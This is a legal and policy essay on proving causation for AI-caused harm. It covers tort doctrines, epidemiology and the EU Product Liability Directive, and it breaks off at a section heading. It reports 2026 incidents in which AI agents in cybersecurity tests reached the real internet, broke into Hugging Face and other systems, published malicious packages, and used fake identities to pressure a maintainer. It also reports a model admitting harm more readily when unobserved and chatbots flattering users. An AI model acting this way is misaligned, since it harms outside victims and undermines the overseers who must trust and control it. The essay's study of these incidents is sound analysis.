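The 2026 break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a company or institute gives an AI agent a hacking challenge and switches off some of its safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the institute's own case.

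| Incident | What was harmed | Who found out | Time from break-in to identifying the model | Records that made this possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Servers, login credentials and some private data | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion; OpenAI identified its agents | About nine days | A security alert and records of the agents' activity |
| Four incidents in Anthropic's tests | Several outside organisations' accounts, data and systems | Anthropic | About seven months in the earliest case | Transcripts of the tests |
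| AISI test, July 2026 | No harm that AISI could identify | AISI's security team | Three days at most | Network monitoring, then transcripts |

While looking for solutions to their test, OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and some of them copied private test data into a public dataset. An OpenAI team had noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion the next day. It had held the records that explained the break-in throughout those four days. If it had kept poorer records, Hugging Face might never have known whom to sue.

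OpenAI now says publicly that its models breached Hugging Face's systems, so factual cause would hardly be in dispute. OpenAI could point out that the agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software, but under the Second Restatement, other people's carelessness would not end strict liability. The type of loss is a bigger obstacle, because a court might not count stolen data or the cost of an investigation as physical harm. Hugging Face could therefore have strong proof of causation and still recover nothing under strict liability, although the CLAIM Act draft, written after these incidents, might cover its losses. In a negligence claim, the warning signs in late May would be useful evidence.

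In each of Anthropic's four incidents, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. One model mistook a real company for the similarly named fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

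Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The open connection was therefore a factual cause, as was the models' behaviour, and a victim would not have to choose between them. The same outside partner built all four tests, so it and Anthropic might well disagree about how to share the cost.

AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

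On these facts a damages claim would probably fail, with or without strict liability, because nobody suffered a loss. If the maintainer had approved the code and its users had lost data, the argument would have been about who should pay. Anthropic could have blamed UK AISI, which opened the connection, switched off safeguards and sometimes worded the task so that the agent wrongly concluded that no permitted solution existed. UK AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour but says they don't fully explain it, because the agent sometimes did the same when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic and UK AISI could also have blamed the maintainer for approving the code.

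### Replaying the AISI incident

During the test, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have attacked because it had mistaken a real maintainer for part of the exercise. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this possibility by rerunning the model from just before the attack.

When a task runs long, the testing software condenses the agent's earlier work into a summary. The researchers added facts to that summary, such as evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue. A separate program simulated the outside world's responses, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

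About four added facts were enough to make the model answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But it still attacked in every observed run, even with sixteen added facts. When a section telling it not to attack was also added, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Correcting the model's mistake about the maintainer did not prevent the attack, so the mistake does not explain it.

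This is the kind of evidence a court would need to decide whether a missing precaution mattered. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people or attacking over the internet. If someone had been injured and had sued AISI over that omission, they could have cited the replay as evidence that an explicit ban would probably have worked, since the model obeyed one in 22 of 25 runs. The evidence is incomplete, because the researchers tested the ban only together with the sixteen facts and put it in the summary rather than in the original instructions. Under strict liability, the injured person would not need this evidence, though Anthropic and AISI might want it when deciding how to split the damages.

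In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of a simulation. It changed this explanation after finding in similar reruns that stronger evidence of a real target made little difference to Mythos 5 until the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The same missing information could therefore be a cause of one incident but not of another.

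Replays can also show whether a different model would have done the same. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model might attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic would find it hard to argue from these figures that any leading model would have behaved like Mythos 5. But Anthropic's newer models more often suspected they were in an alignment test, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect one. GPT-6 Astra usually concluded the responses it received were fake, so its result is also hard to interpret.

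Asking a model why it acted is a poor substitute for rerunning it. Mythos 5 often said that an attack would do harm and then carried one out. Anthropic found that it was more willing to admit possible harm when it was told that no outside observer would see its answers. The researchers at both organisations did not have to rely on its answers, because they had the model, the full transcripts and a record of its reasoning. An injured person would normally have to get these from the developer.

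### Why the known cases are easier than most

In nearly all these cases, someone had kept a log, the victim was identifiable, and a single event, such as a death or a break-in, brought the harm to light. Once the parties know from the log which model was involved, they can argue about what others did, such as a teenager's final act, exposed credentials or a badly configured test, and about whether a supplier or tester should share the cost.

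Lawsuits can make harm from AI look easier to trace than it is. Suppose AI models contribute to 1,000 injuries, and in 950 of them no evidence connects the injury to a model. Every lawsuit will come from the other 50. Someone who read only those lawsuits would find a good log in each and might think that identifying the model was rarely a problem.

Sewell Setzer's case shows how easily AI's possible role in a death can be missed. His therapist had already blamed social media, and according to the complaint, his parents learned what the chatbots were like only after he died. If the messages had been lost, perhaps nobody would have connected his death with AI.

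Anthropic missed one of its own incidents at first. In July, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the first search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence about Anthropic's own tests, but not about models that other people run privately.

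The large scan also began by looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. If a chatbot agreed too readily that a symptom was probably harmless, the conversation would contain no such sign, and neither the patient nor the developer would have a reason to reread it.

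## Why harms from a model's dispositions are hard to trace

The command that switched off the alarm in the flooded street was a single failure. The log recorded when it happened, and a court can consider what would have happened without it. A chatbot's tendency to agree too readily slightly affects thousands of conversations, with no single moment of failure. Most of those conversations end well, but a few more users in every million see a doctor too late than before.

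People also see doctors too late for reasons unrelated to chatbots, such as fear, cost or a busy month at work. A patient who consults a chatbot still decides whether to see a doctor, and may have decided before asking. Even a complete record of the conversation may show only a mildly reassuring answer that a sensible friend might have given.

Economists' two meanings of "cause" help explain the difficulty. As Ben-Shahar describes them, an act is a prospective cause of harm if it makes the harm more likely, and a retrospective cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Researchers can often show that a disposition is a prospective cause, but strict liability keeps the but-for test, which requires a retrospective cause.

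### The probability of causation

When nobody can tell which people a model harmed, a claimant can still estimate the chance of being one of them. The estimate starts from the relative risk, or RR, which is the rate of harm with the model divided by the rate without it. If harm is 1.2 times as common with the model, then for every 100 harms that would have happened anyway there are 20 extra ones. The extra harms are 20 out of 120, or one in six. In general:

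probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose 50 million people use a chatbot, and 100 in every million would suffer a certain harm even without it. The table shows one case where the chatbot has a small effect on that rate and one where it has a large effect.

| | Small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harms per million users without the model | 100 | 100 |
| Harms per million users with the model | 120 | 250 |
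| Relative risk | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total harms among 50 million users | 6,000 | 12,500 |
| Harms that would have happened anyway | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Extra harms | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| Probability of causation | 16.7% | 60% |
| Claimants who pass the more-likely-than-not test | None | All 12,500 |

With the small effect, the model harms 1,000 people and the developer pays nobody, because each of the 6,000 claimants has only a 16.7 per cent chance of being among the 1,000. If the harm is death, that is ten times the ARCH Act's threshold for a catastrophe. With 500 million users there would be 10,000 extra harms, but each claimant's chance would still be 16.7 per cent.

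With the large effect, there is a 60 per cent chance that the developer caused any given claimant's harm, so every claimant can recover in full. The developer therefore pays for all 12,500 harms, including 5,000 that had other causes.

The developer's liability jumps when the rate of harm doubles. At 199 harms per million, the model causes 4,950 harms and the developer pays for none. At 201, it causes 5,050 and the developer pays for all 10,050, including those the model did not cause. Green and colleagues note that some commentators criticise this all-or-nothing approach. Paying every claimant 16.7 or 60 per cent of their loss would make the developer's total bill match the harm its model caused, but the ordinary rule does not allow it.

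### What the formula assumes

The formula is reliable only if the study behind it is sound. Green and colleagues give the example of a study in which heavy drinkers appear to get emphysema, a lung disease, twice as often as other people because more of them smoke. The difference disappears when researchers compare smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers, so the drinking caused none of the disease. A study of chatbots could go wrong in the same way. People who ask a chatbot about a lump may do so because they dislike doctors, and they might have put off an appointment anyway. As more people use chatbots, researchers will also find it harder to recruit non-users who are otherwise similar to users.

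The "rate without the model" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the rate with no chatbot or the rate with a franker one. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with an urgent symptom, 400 would delay seeing a doctor with no chatbot, 300 with the agreeable chatbot, and 200 with a franker one. The agreeable chatbot's relative risk is 1.5 compared with the franker one, which gives a probability of causation of 33 per cent. Compared with no chatbot, its relative risk is 0.75, and the formula gives no useful answer because the chatbot reduces delays overall.

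Even a sound study gives only an average, which may not fit the claimant. Green and colleagues quote researchers who note that a relative risk of 1.5 could come from a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population and almost no added risk in everyone else. The small effect in the table could be similarly uneven. Suppose the chatbot multiplies the risk by six for 4 per cent of its users, perhaps people with severe health anxiety, and does not change it for the rest. Those two million people would suffer 1,200 harms, of which the chatbot would have caused 1,000. A claimant who could prove they belonged to this group would win, because there would be an 83 per cent chance that the chatbot caused their harm.

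The formula can also miss harm that a model brings forward in time. Suppose a chatbot delays a diagnosis and the patient dies after three years instead of seven. Researchers who count deaths over ten years will find the same number with the chatbot as without it, even if it shortened every one of those lives. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, a methods paper on disease and its causes, calls it a common fallacy to treat the formula's result as the probability of causation, because courts also count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later. The damages would be smaller, though, because the patient lost four years rather than a whole life expectancy.

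A model that protects some users while harming others creates a similar problem. In the small-effect case, the chatbot might prevent 30 of the original 100 harms per million and cause 50 new ones. The study would still find 120 harms per million, but the chatbot would have caused 50 of them, or 42 per cent, rather than 17 per cent.

Causes can also combine. Green and colleagues report that smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about ten and asbestos by about five, but the two together multiply it by 50 or 60. Neither number alone gives the right probability for a smoker who worked with asbestos. Similarly, a reassuring chatbot and a strong fear of hospitals might together delay someone from seeking care far longer than either would alone.

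Several of these errors make the formula's result too low. The philosopher Alex Broadbent concludes more generally in *Epidemiological evidence in law* (2015) that the formula gives a minimum for the probability of causation, provided that the relative risk is right and the claimant is typical of the people studied. He uses a relative risk of 20 for smoking and lung cancer, which on his argument means a probability of at least 95 per cent that smoking caused a typical smoker's cancer. If the relative risk is below 2, the claimant needs other evidence, but causation may still be more likely than not.

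### Why a doubled rate is only a rough threshold

The formula gives a result above 50 per cent when the relative risk is above 2. Some American courts let a jury consider specific causation if a study shows that the risk more than doubled, and some require such a study. Others apply the threshold less strictly. Green and colleagues cite a federal court in New Jersey that in 2002 declined to treat a relative risk of 2 as automatic proof and weighed it with the other evidence. In the same year, a court in Kansas held that even a relative risk above 2 might not be enough.

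A claimant can succeed with a lower relative risk by ruling out other causes. Suppose a gene accounts for half of the ordinary cases of a disease, and a chemical adds 50 cases for every 100 ordinary ones, which is a relative risk of 1.5. If a test shows that the claimant does not carry the gene, only 50 ordinary cases remain to compare with the 50 extra ones. Any relative risk above 1.5 would then be enough.

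Ruling out other causes is much harder when the effect is small and the harm depends on a human decision. At a relative risk of 1.2, the claimant has to rule out more than 80 of the 100 ordinary cases per million. There is no equivalent of a genetic test to show that a patient would not have put off the appointment anyway.

There are also reasons to be cautious about a relative risk above 2. Some epidemiologists do not take a link seriously until the relative risk reaches 3, because bias in a study can easily produce a smaller figure. A comment in the Third Restatement, which Open Casebook reproduces, warns courts against taking scientific principles out of context and turning them into fixed legal rules.

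Judges elsewhere also disagree. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, the UK Supreme Court discussed a "doubles the risk" test but did not need to decide whether to adopt it. *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (Laleng and Feeny, 2021) reports that the judges expressed different views and that lawyers still refer to the test. South Korea's Supreme Court was more sceptical in a case about smokers with lung cancer. It reasoned that a disease with many causes could always have had another cause, so a link across a population did not prove what had made an individual ill. Broadbent objects that the court confused proof with certainty, since a civil claimant has to show only that causation is probable.

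The Korean judges' unease is understandable, though. If 60 per cent of the balls in a box are blue and someone hides one behind a screen, a strict frequentist would not say that the hidden ball has a 60 per cent chance of being blue, because it already either is blue or isn't. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, in *Differential Etiology*, draw a related distinction between group studies, which look for the effects of causes, and court cases, which are about one individual. In the large-effect example, all 12,500 claimants have the same evidence and the same 60 per cent figure, and the study gives a judge no reason to believe one of them over another.

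### What experiments on flattery have found

Researchers have begun to measure how a model's dispositions affect its users. The best example is a study of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested eleven leading models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. On average, the models approved of what the user had done 49 per cent more often than people did. When given 2,000 web forum posts in which forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

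They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Some talked to a chatbot that took their side about as often as leading commercial models do, and the others to one that disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, those who had talked to the flattering chatbot were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These were differences of roughly one point and half a point on seven-point scales.

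In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. The effects were larger, and they did not differ significantly between replies that sounded warm and those that sounded mechanical, or between replies the researchers attributed to a person and those they attributed to an AI.

This is good evidence of general causation. The researchers decided which reply each person received, so the results cannot come from stubborn people choosing a flattering chatbot. Studies of poisons seldom have this advantage. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), part of the current manual for American judges, explains that ethics usually prevents researchers from deliberately exposing people to toxic substances, so they have to observe people already exposed. The same constraint applies when a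 chatbot might cause serious harm. No ethics board would let researchers give a flattering chatbot to people with symptoms of cancer and count how many delayed treatment, for example.

The experiments cannot show which participants the flattery affected. Someone unwilling to apologise after the conversation may have been unwilling before it. After disapproving replies, 75 per cent of participants apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person in the quarrel, compared with 50 per cent after flattering replies. The share who did neither therefore doubled from 25 to 50 per cent, which gives a relative risk of 2 and a probability of causation of exactly 50 per cent. If failing to apologise were an injury that people could sue over, each claimant would fall just short of proving that the flattery was more likely than not the cause.

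Even that ratio depends on the comparison. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one and did not test a neutral one, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. A developer would argue that the fair comparison is with a neutral model or with no advice at all, and either might give a smaller ratio.

A refusal to apologise is also only one step towards a loss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a friendship ends in 40 per cent of quarrels without an apology and 20 per cent of quarrels with one. If a quarter of people who use the disapproving chatbot do not apologise, 25 per cent of the friendships end. If half of those who use the flattering one do not apologise, 30 per cent end. The flattery doubles the number of people who fail to apologise but multiplies the number of lost friendships by only 1.2, so the probability of causation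 is 50 per cent for a missing apology and 16.7 per cent for a lost friendship. Each further human decision between the model and the injury tends to weaken the causal link.

Claimants could have a stronger case if they belonged to an especially susceptible group, like the 4 per cent of users in the earlier example. In the experiments, however, the effects persisted after the researchers took account of age, personality and familiarity with AI, which suggests that flattery influences almost anybody. It had more influence in one experiment on people who thought their adviser was objective, and in another on people with a favourable view of AI, but neither trait would be easy to prove years later.

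Most people would not notice the influence. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as fair, honest or objective. They also trusted it more than the disapproving one and were more willing to use it again. Someone who has lost a friend after taking its advice is therefore unlikely to blame the chatbot, let alone sue its developer.

### The case that most AI harm will be traceable

Weil's case for liability relies on his expectation that harm from AI will be fairly easy to trace. For climate change, he would tax carbon, because scientists can estimate how much damage a ton of carbon dioxide does but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. The risk created by an AI company's decisions is hard to estimate in advance, but he predicts that the harms will be "more concentrated and traceable (though not perfectly so)" to particular systems and the companies behind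 them.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and the drug makes them ill. The trial's records would identify each participant and the messages that persuaded them. A few might have joined anyway, but most of the hundred participants could probably prove their cases. The 2026 break-ins also support his prediction, since the transcripts showed which model had attacked whom.

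His prediction is reasonable for dangerous actions by advanced systems, which were his main subject. Flattery is more like carbon dioxide, in that researchers can measure its average effect, at least on people's attitudes, but nobody can identify the individuals it harmed.

Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that liability cannot realistically deal with structural harms, such as AI-generated misinformation that affects an election, or with very indirect ones. One of his examples is a developer that publishes details of its methods, which helps its rivals catch up and pushes the leading companies to take less care. Each late diagnosis, by contrast, is an ordinary injury to one person, with few steps between the conversation with a chatbot and the harm. If a doctor had given the same bad advice, the patient could sue for malpractice. Strict liability may therefore miss many harms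 that look like typical tort claims, as well as the unusual ones Weil lists.

Ramakrishnan thinks people have exaggerated the legal problems that opaque models create, at least for narrow systems such as self-driving cars, because courts can judge a carmaker by its accident rates. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody could prove carelessness. But accident rates describe a group, and they help with causation only because everyone knows which car hit the pedestrian. For the late-diagnosed patient, the main obstacle is showing what the patient would have done after a franker answer. Engineers would not know this even if they could explain every calculation behind the chatbot's answer.

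### Rerunning the model

In one respect, a model is easier to investigate than a person. A developer that has kept a model and the record of a conversation can come close to restoring the model's earlier state, as researchers did after the UK AI Security Institute's incident, whereas nobody can return a driver's brain to its state before a crash. The developer can load the same version with the same settings, give it the same messages, change one thing, and see whether the answer changes.

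Most models choose their words partly at random, so repeating a conversation once proves little. Suppose the late-diagnosed patient's lawyers run the conversation 1,000 times with the original chatbot and 1,000 times with a version that a developer trained to be franker. The original advises waiting in 900 runs and the franker version in 300. The disposition accounts for about 600 of the 900 bad answers, so the chance that it produced the answer the patient received is roughly two-thirds.

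This is evidence about the patient's own conversation, which a population study cannot provide. Smoking cases lack such evidence because nobody can rerun a smoker's life without the cigarettes. When an agent acts on its own, a rerun may settle most of the causal dispute. If the model in the flood case switches off the alarm in 95 of 100 runs, and a version without the disposition to work around obstacles never does, the householders can show that the disposition caused the flood. So harm from a disposition can be traceable when the model acts directly and leaves a record.

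However, developers cannot always make a model less flattering without changing its other behavior. An added instruction to be frank may also make the model more cautious on every other subject. Training a franker version alters millions of numbers inside the model, so the new version may give a different answer for reasons unrelated to flattery. A developer could reasonably object that the lawyers had compared two different products.

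Lawyers cannot rerun a conversation without a log of it. The patient may have deleted the conversation, or the company may have erased it before anyone diagnosed the illness. Lawyers could test the model on typical questions about similar symptoms, but this would show only how it usually behaves, so the patient would again have to rely on evidence about a group.

The model may also have changed. Developers update and replace their models often, and a patient may discover a late diagnosis years after the conversation. If the company has deleted the old weights, tests on the current version reveal little about the one that gave the advice. A patient who consulted the chatbot repeatedly over a year may have used several versions without knowing it.

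Open weights solve the storage problem, because anyone who kept a copy can test the model at any time. But when people run the model privately, the developer has no log, and Ramakrishnan warns that victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show that the attacker used that model at all. The attacker may also have retrained it, in which case rerunning the published version would test the wrong model.

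Even a perfect rerun shows only how the model would have responded, not what this patient would have done. The chance that the disposition produced the bad answer is two-thirds. If half of the patients who waited would have gone to a doctor after a franker answer, the chance that the disposition caused this patient's delay is half of two-thirds, or one in three. If the franker version had advised going to a doctor in all 1,000 runs, the chance would still be one in two.

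Longer conversations make this problem worse. Each of the 800 participants who discussed a real quarrel exchanged eight rounds of messages with the chatbot. If the chatbot's first answer changes in a rerun, the user's second message no longer fits, because it was a reply to the original answer. The lawyers then have to invent the user's remaining messages or have another program simulate them, and the opposing lawyers can dispute every line.

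Sometimes a patient's own words or actions are evidence that they would have sought care if the chatbot had answered differently. One patient might have written that they would go to the hospital that evening if the chatbot thought it necessary. Another might have cancelled an appointment minutes after reading that the symptom was probably nothing. With a log of the conversation and a rerun of the model, either could have a strong case. But a person who already suspects that a symptom is harmless usually hasn't booked an appointment, so they can't point to a cancellation as evidence.

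## Legal rules that ease the proof of causation

Most rules that courts and legislatures have made to ease the proof of causation help claimants who cannot identify which of several companies injured them, or cannot prove that a product's defect caused their injury. Few of these rules help the patients diagnosed late, who cannot show that any product delayed their diagnosis.

### When several companies could be responsible

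In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired shotguns at a quail in the direction of their companion, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The chance that each man had fired it was only 50 per cent, so Summers could not meet the ordinary standard of proof against either. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the pellet was not his, a rule known as alternative liability.

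Under alternative liability, the claimant normally has to sue everyone who could have caused the injury and show that each acted wrongfully. Suppose two AI agents from different developers break into a hospital's network on the same night, and one of them deletes the patient records. If the hospital can prove both break-ins but not which agent deleted the records, each developer would be liable unless it proved that its agent did not delete them.

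The rule in Summers v. Tice does not help most patients who are diagnosed late. Summers knew that one of the hunters had shot him, whereas a patient may have delayed only because they were reluctant to see a doctor. The rule might help someone who asked three chatbots about a symptom, was given the same reassurance by each, and can prove that they would otherwise have gone to hospital that day. That patient would be unable to prove only which answer had persuaded them.

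### Market-share liability

Alternative liability becomes impractical when there are hundreds of possible defendants. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage that caused cancer many years later in some daughters of the women who took it. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and few daughters could find out which one had supplied their mothers. The California Supreme Court let a daughter sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company had to pay a share of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the doses her mother took.

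If a company sold 10 per cent of the drug and pays 10 per cent of every daughter's damages, its total payments roughly match the harm its own doses caused. Nearly every individual payment is the wrong amount, though, since the company pays something to many women whose mothers never took its product.

In *Holding AI Accountable*, Anat Lior (2024) argues for applying the rule to AI, noting that a few large companies dominate the industry, that their models resemble one another, and that some harms may appear only years later, for instance after AI-assisted gene editing. She expects the rule to encourage companies to document and track their products, because a company with good records can show that its model was not involved. She acknowledges that American courts have been reluctant to apply the rule beyond DES. They have usually required the products to be fungible, meaning that one company's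 version is interchangeable with another's.

AI models are much less interchangeable than DES pills. In the simulated attack scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 1 per cent. Suppose that two companies sell models that differ this much, and that the safer model has 70 per cent of the market. If a victim cannot tell which model attacked, market-share liability makes the safer company pay 70 per cent of the damages. If a court instead multiplied each company's market share by its model's attack rate and split the damages in proportion to the results, the safer company would pay about 4 per cent.

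Market-share liability may suit flattery better, since Cheng and colleagues found flattery to be widespread among leading models. But the claimant must first prove that the type of product caused the injury. Many of the DES daughters had a cancer so rare in young women that it pointed to the drug. Late diagnosis, by contrast, is common, and a patient who cannot show that a chatbot caused the delay gains nothing from a rule that divides damages among chatbot companies. The rule would also be hard to apply to open-weight models, because nobody knows how much people use privately run copies.

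### Liability for raising a risk

English law has gone further for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers with the disease had each been carelessly exposed to asbestos dust by more than one employer, and doctors could not tell which employer's dust had started the cancer. The House of Lords held that a worker need only prove that an employer had materially increased the risk of the disease.

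Under *Fairchild*, any one of the employers could have to pay full damages. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, which a court could estimate from how long and how heavily it had exposed the worker. Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within months, in the Compensation Act 2006, because workers were losing the shares owed by employers that had gone out of business. *Barker* still applies to other diseases within the exception. In 2016 the Court of Appeal applied it to a lung cancer case in which the six employers sued accounted for about 35 per cent of the man's exposure, so they paid about 35 per cent of his damages.

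*Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) shows how far this departs from the more-likely-than-not test. Enid Costello had worked at a factory that exposed her to small amounts of asbestos, and she had also breathed the low levels in her town's air. The trial judge found that the factory had increased her risk of mesothelioma by 18 per cent. On the usual formula, the probability that the factory caused her illness was about 15 per cent, but her family recovered full damages.

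For the chatbot with 50 million users and a relative risk of 1.2, the probability of causation is slightly higher, at 16.7 per cent. If English courts treated late diagnosis as they treat mesothelioma, all 6,000 claimants would recover in full, and the developer would pay for six times as much harm as its model had caused. If they followed *Barker*, each claimant would recover about a sixth of their damages.

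English courts are unlikely to do either. They have limited the exception to cases in which science cannot identify the source of the harm and every possible source works in the same way. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a hospital gave a premature baby too much oxygen and he became nearly blind. Excess oxygen can cause blindness, but so can several conditions that affect premature babies, and he had those too. The Lords refused to infer that the oxygen was responsible, and in *Fairchild* they approved that decision. The late-diagnosed patient is in the same position as that baby, because fear of hospitals and a busy month at work are different kinds of cause from a chatbot's reassurance. Someone who consulted several flattering chatbots over a year has a better argument, but only about how to divide responsibility among the chatbots.

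### Paying in proportion to the probability

Proportional liability applies whenever causation is uncertain. The court multiplies the claimant's loss by the probability that the defendant caused it, whether or not that probability exceeds 50 per cent.

If each late diagnosis in the small-effect example costs the patient $60,000 and all 6,000 patients sue, each receives a sixth of the loss, or $10,000. The developer pays $60 million in total, the cost of the 1,000 extra harms it caused. In the large-effect example, 12,500 patients each receive 60 per cent of their loss, so the developer pays for 7,500 harms, again the number it caused. The developer's bill no longer jumps when the rate of harm doubles.

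Ben-Shahar traces the economic case for this rule to Shavell. If the probability that a company caused the harm is 40 per cent in every case, the company escapes every claim under the ordinary test. Economists call this problem recurring misses. A disposition is likely to produce recurring misses because the same small effect is present in every claim.

The sum each person receives depends on what the court compares the chatbot with when it estimates the probability of causation. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with an urgent symptom, each of the 300 who delayed would receive a third of their loss if the court compared the agreeable chatbot with a franker one, and nothing if it compared the chatbot with no chatbot. Strict liability for releasing a model seems to require a comparison with no model, so adding proportional liability might not help these patients unless the legislature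 also specified the comparison.

American courts already use a form of proportional liability in some malpractice cases. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor in Massachusetts failed to test a patient who turned out to have stomach cancer. Prompt treatment would have given the patient a 37.5 per cent chance of survival, so his family's claim would have failed under the ordinary test. The state's highest court treated the lost chance as an injury in itself and upheld damages based on that percentage. The House of Lords rejected a similar claim by three votes to two in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor had wrongly told Malcolm Gregg that a lump was harmless, and the resulting nine-month delay reduced his chance of a cure from 42 to 25 per cent.

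A chatbot's advice could reduce a patient's chances in the same way. But nobody doubted that the doctors had delayed treatment, and the lost-chance rule deals with uncertainty about how much the delay mattered medically. A chatbot user must also prove that a franker answer would have led them to act. In claims over lost opportunities, English courts have held that claimants must prove on the balance of probabilities what they themselves would have done. A court that took the same approach to chatbots would award nothing to a patient with a one-in-three chance of having acted differently.

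### The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive

European legislators have chosen to ease the proof of causation with presumptions rather than percentages. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It expressly treats software as a product, and it counts companies that develop AI systems as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

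Article 10 begins with the traditional rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then creates several presumptions:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.
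- The court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect".
- The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they cannot prove is likely.

Technical or scientific complexity is the main reason for a court to find that a claimant faces excessive difficulty. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives examples in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose. One is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Claimants have to argue that they face such difficulty, but need not prove it. The legislators wanted to ease the burden of proof without reversing it, so they adopted a lower standard than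 the high degree of probability that many European courts demand.

The defendant can rebut any of the presumptions with evidence that the product was safe or that something else caused the damage. It also has separate defences, including one for defects that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product. If they don't, a developer might rely on it when a model behaves in a way that no existing test could have detected. Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity would not allow that defence.

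Once a claim is plausible, Article 9 also lets a court order the defendant to disclose evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This may include documents the defendant has to create by compiling or sorting existing evidence. A court could therefore order a developer to produce chat logs, and perhaps a summary of similar complaints. It is less clear whether the court could order the developer to rerun the conversation, because that would create new evidence.

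### Which harms the directive covers

Only individuals can claim under the directive, although other people may sue on their behalf. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally. It excludes purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination. The flooded householders and the late-diagnosed patients could claim, but the victims of the phishing agent could not, and neither could Hugging Face, because it is a company.

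Chatbot advice raises a further problem, because the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who had a toxic skin reaction after following an Austrian newspaper column, which said to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The developer in the drain case could argue that a chatbot's answer is also information. The injured man could reply that the European Parliament and Council describe AI systems as products capable of causing damage when they run, and that a chatbot produces its advice by running. No court has yet applied the new directive to this question.

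### How the presumptions would apply to a disposition

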